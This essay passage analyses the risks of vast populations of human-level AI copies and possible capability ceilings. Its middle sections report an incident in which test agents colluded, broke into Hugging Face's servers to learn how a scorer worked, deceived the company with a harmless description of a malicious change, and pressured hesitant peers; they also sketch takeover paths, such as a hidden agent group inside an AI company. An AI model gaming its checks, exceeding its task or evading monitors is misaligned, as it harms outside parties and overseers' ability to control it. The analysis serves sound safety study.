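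Neither advantage threatens civilisation unless the copies act together. If they had many different aims, their world might resemble the present one, where many people would like to do harm but are outnumbered. In the interview, Karnofsky describes this as a possible good ending, in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and help detect and stop them. A large population then protects people, because if 1 percent of 300 million copies were dangerous, the other 297 million could oppose them.

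With a single model, however, the split is unlikely to be 1 to 99. If training leaves that model with a harmful aim, nearly every copy may have it. Karnofsky similarly argues that rival companies' AIs would fail to balance one another if they have more in common with each other than with people and decide to cooperate.

### Switching off the hardware

One objection is that copies run on hardware that people own. At Karnofsky's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, a GB200 chip that achieves 10 percent of its rated speed could run ten copies. His 300 million copies would need 30 million such chips, nearly nine times the number of GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the world will have enough within two years of that date. But the chips will be in large data centres owned by many companies and governments, and nobody could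 hide them.

Karnofsky argues that the copies wouldn't need to hide the servers they run on, because people would run them for profit. The copies would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning. In the meantime, they could persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or make a company's own servers appear to be doing normal work. A hidden group could be quite small, since a thousand chips could run 10,000 copies.

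The off switch is therefore useful only if people know when to use it and are willing to. A bank that relied on copies for most of its work would have to close to shut them down, so its managers would want strong evidence first. Governments might be even more reluctant. If the United States and China were racing to build the most powerful AI, each might put its systems in fortified sites to keep the other out, which would also make the systems harder for anyone else to shut down.

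### What the first copies could do

Another objection is that most knowledge work gives a worker little power. A million AI copies that prepare tax returns have no more control over an army than a million human accountants do. The need for factories and tests would delay even a brilliant weapon design. It isn't obvious that a company could organise hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, let alone that they could turn their output into military strength.

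This objection is strong for now, but it depends on how people use AI. A copy that prepares taxes has the same weights as one that writes military software, so its current job doesn't limit its skills. Karnofsky expects that by the time copies are numerous, companies and armies will be using them to operate vehicles, robots and drones. The danger may therefore depend more on what the copies are connected to than on how many there are, since ten thousand running a country's air defences could do more harm than many millions working in its accounting firms.

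The number of copies would also be much lower if human-level AI arrived soon. Karnofsky's estimate assumes an enormous training run, completed around 2036. A developer that started with the 139,000 copies calculated earlier for a more ordinary run would take a little over six years to reach 300 million if the number grew 3.4-fold a year, or less than two and a half years at Forethought's 25-fold rate.

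In either case, people would have some time to notice problems while the population was small. This is somewhat reassuring if people can tell from a small population what a large one would do, and if a small one can't already cause serious harm. An incident in the summer of 2026 bears on both conditions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task, but many cooperated, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took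 part in the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the technical account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

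The agents were trying to pass their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the automated scorer. METR's investigators concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as aiming to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

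The incident gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption of a shared aim, because the agents didn't need a common plan from the start. Their similar tasks gave them similar problems, and they came to act together by messaging each other. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

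The agents also cooperated more closely than most strangers would. One agent issued about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some agents running out of budget agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own task but might give the others useful information. The investigators judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it ran for a long time.

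But the group was often disorganised. OpenAI describes agents that interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead. The shared message board became so crowded that agents started setting up separate inboxes. These problems would presumably be much worse with hundreds of millions of copies, so the cooperation of 700 agents is weak evidence that an entire population could act as one.

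The agents' abilities were also uneven. They found previously unknown weaknesses in real systems, which few professionals can do, yet they spent days on a goal that a sensible employee would have abandoned. The incident therefore shows what several hundred very skilled hackers with poor judgment can do, and is not an exact guide to what competent professionals would do. It also provides no evidence that the agents wanted lasting power. Wijk and colleagues add that they had to rely heavily on AI to analyse the records, and that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

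Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, whose estimates Karnofsky used, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the incident with the simple cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, and feels that it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six more months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. As the company handed over more of its work, the group might gain control of AI development, and eventually of governments and armies that relied on it.

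Readers of her post questioned how a takeover could happen so soon, and one suggested that she was predicting only the first of these steps within six months. It is unclear what "50 percent" would measure. The later steps also depend on successively more capable models, so her scenario goes beyond Karnofsky's, in which ability stays the same. For a population that stays at the human level, the incident is much better evidence of serious sabotage than of takeover.

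### Would any of the copies report the others?

A large conspiracy is hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of warning people, about 300 would do so. With only 1,200 copies, almost certainly none would.

In July, no agent warned anyone. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found between three and six that had considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it. A larger group might stay just as silent, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If the agents' choices had been independent, this result would suggest that fewer than about one in 400 copies would give a warning, which would still allow hundreds of thousands of warnings from Karnofsky's population.

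Agents refused to take part more often than they reported the attack. OpenAI found that some decided it was unethical and left. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second objected that this would be manipulative. A different agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after one of the others told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents' objections did not stop the attack, because hundreds of others were willing to continue.

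Copies assigned to watch for trouble may do better than copies that happen to see it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first revealing the attack. OpenAI later tested its monitoring system on the records and estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The METR investigation suggests that using a model to check its own copies is risky, though. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, it did not make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face by giving a malicious change a harmless description. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

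### One fault in every copy

Copies of a model don't need hostile aims to cause a disaster, because they all share the model's faults. Suppose a million copies each do one structural calculation a day, and on average one calculation in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there are about 100 a day, and inspectors can plan for them. But the same average could come from a rare condition that makes every copy fail on one day in 27 years, which would produce a million dangerous mistakes that day after decades without any.

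Human professions have shared faults too, such as an error in a standard textbook, but engineers have different teachers and habits, so some of them usually notice. The agents in July had little such variety to correct a mistaken belief they shared. They thought the scorer would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the right answer and kept working without improving their scores.

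This error came partly from the agents reading the same research paper, and messages then spread it, so the weights weren't the only cause. Other similarities are harder to attribute to messages. Two agents apparently unaware of each other introduced personal inboxes within about five hours. Copies that face the same problem may often have the same idea, and a bad idea would spread just as easily.

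Identical copies are also much easier to correct than people. A developer that finds a fault can replace every copy with a repaired version, whereas retraining a million engineers would take years. But someone has to notice the fault first, and each new version can introduce another. Companies can reduce the danger by releasing new versions gradually and using different models for important checks. The July attackers included two models, but both came from OpenAI, so they may have been too similar for one to restrain the other.

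### A workforce that needs no consent

A workforce of copies could be dangerous even if it had no faults and did exactly what its owner wanted. Karnofsky says in the interview that he would still work full-time on AI in such a world, because whoever led the field, or was least cautious, could gain enormous power. He also thinks it matters a lot who has powerful AI first and what they use it for. He points out that he isn't a neutral observer of the industry, because his wife is president of Anthropic.

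The number of copies matters because power has always depended on other people's cooperation. A president who wants to rig an election or fire on a crowd needs officials and soldiers, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing them takes time and warns everyone else. An AI copy that refuses takes almost no effort to replace. Its owner can restart it with a different explanation of the task as many times as necessary, and it won't remember having refused.

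A developer could train the model to reject illegal orders. That might be a stronger safeguard than human conscience, because every copy would refuse, including those in junior positions. But whoever controls the weights could train the refusal away. Whether 300 million workers refused would then depend on the few people with access to the training process. Someone with that access could also add a secret loyalty that every copy would share.

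Some safety work could make this problem worse. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which might have kept many agents out of the July attack. But this training does nothing to stop an owner from using authorised orders to seize power, so a model that always obeys its owner is safest when other people can remove the owner.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have a reason to listen to them. If copies did most of the work and the companies that owned them paid the taxes, strikes would achieve little and governments could more easily ignore public anger. Each step might look sensible, such as a ministry replacing a slow department with copies or a company cutting its wage bill. Restrepo's forecast that workers' share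 of income will fall towards zero is consistent with this.

How far this would go is uncertain. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens would still have votes and courts, and could own shares in the companies that run the copies. These protections would be most useful if countries strengthened them while governments and companies still needed human workers, because people would have less bargaining power afterwards.

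A large population of competent, obedient AI copies may be nearly as dangerous as superintelligence in helping someone concentrate power, even if the copies think no better than people. This is because a would-be dictator needs reliable officers and clerks more than geniuses.

### What greater quality would add

The added danger of quality superintelligence is clearest in secret planning. A large number of human-level copies can produce more records than anyone can read. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model time, and still couldn't read most of the records closely. With more time and readers, they could have understood nearly all of them, but that wouldn't be enough to understand a superintelligence's plan if it depended on ideas beyond human reach.

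A superintelligence would also need fewer accomplices. The human-level copies in Karnofsky's argument have to agree on an aim, divide the work and avoid being reported, and they need a great deal of hardware. A superintelligence might need only a few copies on a few machines. Most of the objections to his argument would then be weaker, because they concern the difficulty of running and coordinating a huge population.

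A superhuman AI might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Human-level copies could help make known weapons, including biological ones, and millions of competent biologists with harmful aims would be a grave threat. But defenders would have the same knowledge and could use their own copies to work on vaccines and detection. Human-level copies could also change politics greatly by giving every voter a personal canvasser, but each canvasser would be only as convincing as a skilled person. A superhuman persuader might convince the people responsible for controlling it.

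Karnofsky regards these powers as possible but uncertain, and prefers an argument that doesn't need them. Sceptics who expect small returns to greater intelligence would think it adds little to the danger already posed by a large number of human-level copies. If the returns are large, however, the balance between attack and defence changes. People can use a larger number of safe human-level copies to defend against dangerous ones, but they might need another superintelligence to defend against a superintelligence, and would have to trust it without being able to follow its reasoning.

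## What a human-level ceiling would have to limit

If superintelligence would add more danger than extra copies would, a government might want to ban it but still allow as many professional-level copies as people can pay for. The law would have to specify which systems exceed the limit. This is hard because a company can often use extra computing power to get better answers without changing the model.

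### How the budget changes the score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks, which it measures by how long a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a regulator set the limit at one working day, the same model would be legal with the smaller token budget and illegal with the larger one.

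The larger budget of 50 million tokens is reasonable. It costs $34 at 68 cents per million tokens, the average price that American businesses paid in September 2026. The best models cost more than average, but two days of a security specialist's time also costs more than $34.

In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) points out that a score at one fixed budget is good enough if scores soon level off, but is less informative if they keep rising. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, and proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute instead. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, which link safeguards to dangerous capabilities, to reflect what people could realistically do with a lot of compute.

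McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for AISI. They gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. Average scores rose by these amounts:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
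| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. In medicine, over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

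These figures warrant some caution. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. Models also got credit for any right answer, even if they later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

Newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A regulator that always tested models with the same modest budget would therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

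None of this shows that a bigger budget can produce quality superintelligence. People can already do this kind of work, and a professional can readily complete a 14-hour hacking task. Most of the evidence is about systems moving from below the professional level to above it. GPT-6 Astra's later Erdős solutions hint that larger budgets may also help with problems nobody had solved, though the researchers changed more than the budget.

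A limit on tokens per run would be easy to evade. The company could stop a copy at the limit, have it write a summary, and give the summary to a new copy, much as the AISI researchers did within a single attempt. The rule would have to limit spending on a whole task, and someone would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

### Training the work of many copies into one model

Even a limit on whole tasks would not cover the computing power a company had already spent teaching one model to do what previously took a group. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this with debates in *AgentArk*. Typically, five copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's reasoning, and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to the right answer, and especially value cases where a copy corrected its own mistake after criticism.

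They then train a single model on this material using three methods, which can be combined. The model can imitate the successful reasoning, study several different routes to the same answer, or practise on its own while another model scores each step. The last method gave the most reliable gains.

On average, the trained models did 4.8 percent better than before and only slightly worse than the full debate. Gains averaged 4 to 6 percent on the kind of questions used in training, but only 1 to 3 percent on other kinds. Larger debates added little. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing from more than five debaters and sometimes got worse, while one with 8 billion kept improving with 10 and then 20 debaters, but by less each time.

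The debaters in the main experiments were copies of a larger model than the one being trained. The results therefore show small models catching up with a larger one, which would not break a ceiling that the larger one already met. The worrying case is a loop in which the strongest model learns from the joint work of its own copies, the improved copies work together on harder problems, and the company trains the model again on the results. Something similar has worked in the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the moves that its own search had selected and became stronger than any human player.

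But most professional work doesn't have a clear winner the way Go does. Luo and colleagues also needed the right answers to choose which reasoning to keep. The loop could probably go furthest in mathematics and code, where a computer can check work that the people who set it couldn't do themselves.

Such a model can need so little compute to run that it could easily stay under a regulator's limit on inference compute, even though thousands of copies had helped train it.

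### Seven possible limits

A rule could restrict computing power, test results, or the ways in which people use the copies. These options differ in how much of the gain from copies they keep and how far they reduce the danger:

| Limit on | Gains from copies | Danger from copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Nearly all remain | Almost unchanged |
| Inference compute per project | Remain for separate jobs, shrink for large joint projects | Lower, because fewer copies can act together |
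| Measured capability | Remain up to the line | Unchanged up to the line |
| Number of copies | Shrink, unless the remaining copies run faster | Lower, with the same exception |
| Speed | Mostly remain, but urgent work slows down | Lower, because people have longer to respond |
| Autonomy | Much smaller, because people must approve the work | Lower for unauthorised actions, but not for an owner's misuse |
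| Automated AI research | Remain elsewhere, but copies get cheaper more slowly | Little changed at first |

Only a limit on measured capability would restrict quality directly. Besides a budget, it would have to specify which tasks count, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. A rule based on a system's best task would forbid many useful systems, while a rule based on its worst task, such as reading floor plans, would allow a system that was superhuman at nearly everything else.

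Limiting the number of copies would achieve little by itself. On Epoch AI's idealised rack of chips, a company could give up over 90 percent of its copies without losing output, because the rest would run faster. With only a speed limit, the company could use the same chips to run more copies at a slower pace. Together, the two rules would limit the total amount of AI work, but this total produces the fast growth in the economic models.

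A limit on autonomy addresses the danger from large numbers of copies more directly. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to carry out if a person had had to approve every contact with an outside computer. But the time people need to check the work would limit growth. The rule also would not stop an owner from using obedient copies to seize power, since the owner would approve every step.

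A ban on automated AI research would do the most to keep copies from building AI better than themselves. It would be hard to enforce, because the copies that write a bank's software can also write training code. It would also have an economic cost, because much of the growth in Hanson's model comes from falling computer prices, and cheaper copies depend partly on better algorithms. Human researchers would still find them, but probably more slowly.

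### What the proposals restrict

Existing law contains no ceiling. The thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) only trigger extra duties, and they count only training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To illustrate what these thresholds leave out, Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the system made repeated attempts and reasoned for longer.

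The most detailed proposal for a ceiling is *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He would limit the total compute behind any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Both numbers are starting points that governments could adjust. The proposal's website still lists compute caps among its four main measures.

The definitions matter as much as the numbers. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total covers every computation that could have affected the output, including training. If a larger model helped train a smaller one, the larger model's training counts too. A company therefore couldn't hide the work of many copies by training it into one model. Copies that send each other messages would presumably count as one system, and copies doing unrelated jobs as separate ones.

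The running limit is high even for copies that work together. The professional-level copies in the earlier example each used 10¹³ FLOP per second, so ten million of them could cooperate on one project. If the regulator counted the rated speed of the chips instead of the operations they perform, one million could. Aguirre writes that "we don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", but his running limit would allow a million professional-level copies to cooperate.

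The limit on total compute would constrain such a project more tightly. At the maximum rate, the project would use up 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, even if training had used none of it. But AI work no longer counts towards the total if a person significantly changes it before passing it on. A company might therefore keep a project going by having its staff rework the results every few months.

Aguirre's training limit could stop AI well short of the professional level or allow it to go far past, depending on how much compute human-level AI takes to train, which is hard to say. Karnofsky's estimate assumed 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, as in the earlier examples, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the limit.

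Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they tripled training efficiency each year, then in three years 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to train a model that now needs 27 times as much. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's plan allows for this, but he acknowledges that if algorithms improve quickly, computing power might eventually become a poor guide to ability.

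Aguirre therefore uses the caps mainly as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. For AGI, he relies on liability and licensing, which would be strictest for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of these systems would need approval before training and, before release, would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm is bounded. They could also be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. In a footnote, he adds that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously.

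Aguirre concedes that human-level AI is arguably manageable, since the world already contains many clever people and mostly manages them. But he argues that AI would not stay at that level, because companies would compete to go further and the systems could help design their successors. If he is right, a ceiling on capability also requires a limit on automated AI research.

To enforce the caps, he wants chips that need regular permission to keep running. He thinks governments could introduce this requirement through the existing supply chain, because only a few companies make advanced chips, and that cheating would often require tampering with the hardware. Other methods of controlling AI in use look weaker. Ansari rates twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting it and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none is adequate against a technically capable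 state that runs the system itself, and a treaty between rival powers would have to bind such states.

The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Its only definition of superintelligence is in an introductory note, which says companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

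This threshold is very high. It would allow a system that matched the best expert in every field, and might allow one that was far better at mathematics than any human but still a mediocre writer. The note does not specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together, so it is unclear whether a huge group of professional-level copies would exceed the threshold. Whoever wrote the law would have to settle these questions, though a signatory could reasonably reply that a public statement doesn't need the precision of a law.

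Calls for restraint in late 2026 were no more exact. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The ban could leave room for better professional-level systems, while the pause would also stop work on those, including automated research on the newest models.

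### What the United States and China mean by superintelligence

A ceiling that bound rival powers would need a definition both accepted. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Its first deadline is in November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the name does not refer to a particular level of ability. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". UA.News attributes the term to the Trump administration (*Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*), and VOA explains that "SI" means what people commonly call AI.

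Under this usage, an ordinary chatbot counts as superintelligence. When Trump says he opposes any global rules to "control or stifle" superintelligence, he seems to mean AI in general. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence in the stricter sense could agree with him about nearly every AI product now on sale.

The dialogue's stated aims do not include a ceiling either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the two countries to avoid misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Work on testing could still help with a later ceiling. If Chinese evaluators allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and American evaluators allowed 50 million, they could test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeded the ceiling.

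Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The governments did not include this in any written statement. Such a rule limits autonomy and would apply equally to weak and highly capable models.

### What people expect to lose

Aguirre argues that we may lose "surprisingly little" by closing off AGI and superintelligence. He thinks medical researchers need powerful tools more than they need artificial colleagues, and notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained larger ones. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the Statement, the actor Stephen Fry says that to get the most from AI, there is "simply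 no need" for superintelligence.

Others expect much more from systems above a human-level ceiling. Amodei hopes that his "country of geniuses" will bring rapid progress against disease, and Trump warns that regulation could destroy AI's "tremendous potential". Even *Keep the Future Human* accepts that cures would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

These people have more than one ceiling in mind. Aguirre would allow tools that are superhuman at a narrow task or about as able as people at many tasks, but not autonomous experts. His plan would therefore give up much of what large numbers of independent copies could do, as well as whatever only superintelligence could do. A ceiling that allowed autonomous copies at the level of a good professional should give up less, if the copies could be kept under control. Even if Aguirre is too optimistic about tools, such a ceiling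 might still give up little.

A ceiling at the level of a good professional would forbid Amodei's geniuses. The Statement might not forbid them, because they need not outperform every human at essentially everything. His hopes for medicine are therefore a strong argument against a ceiling at the professional level, but a much weaker one against the Statement's higher ceiling. Fry is talking about a power that people could neither understand nor control, which is close to quality superintelligence. Trump's warning covers AI of any kind.

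The remaining disagreement is about waiting. Aguirre argues that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit, except those who die in the meantime. If a disease kills a million people a year, a five-year delay in curing it means about five million more deaths. Aguirre would weigh those deaths against the chance that everyone dies. But the delay lasts only from when a superintelligence would have found the cure until people find it themselves with whatever AI the ceiling allows.
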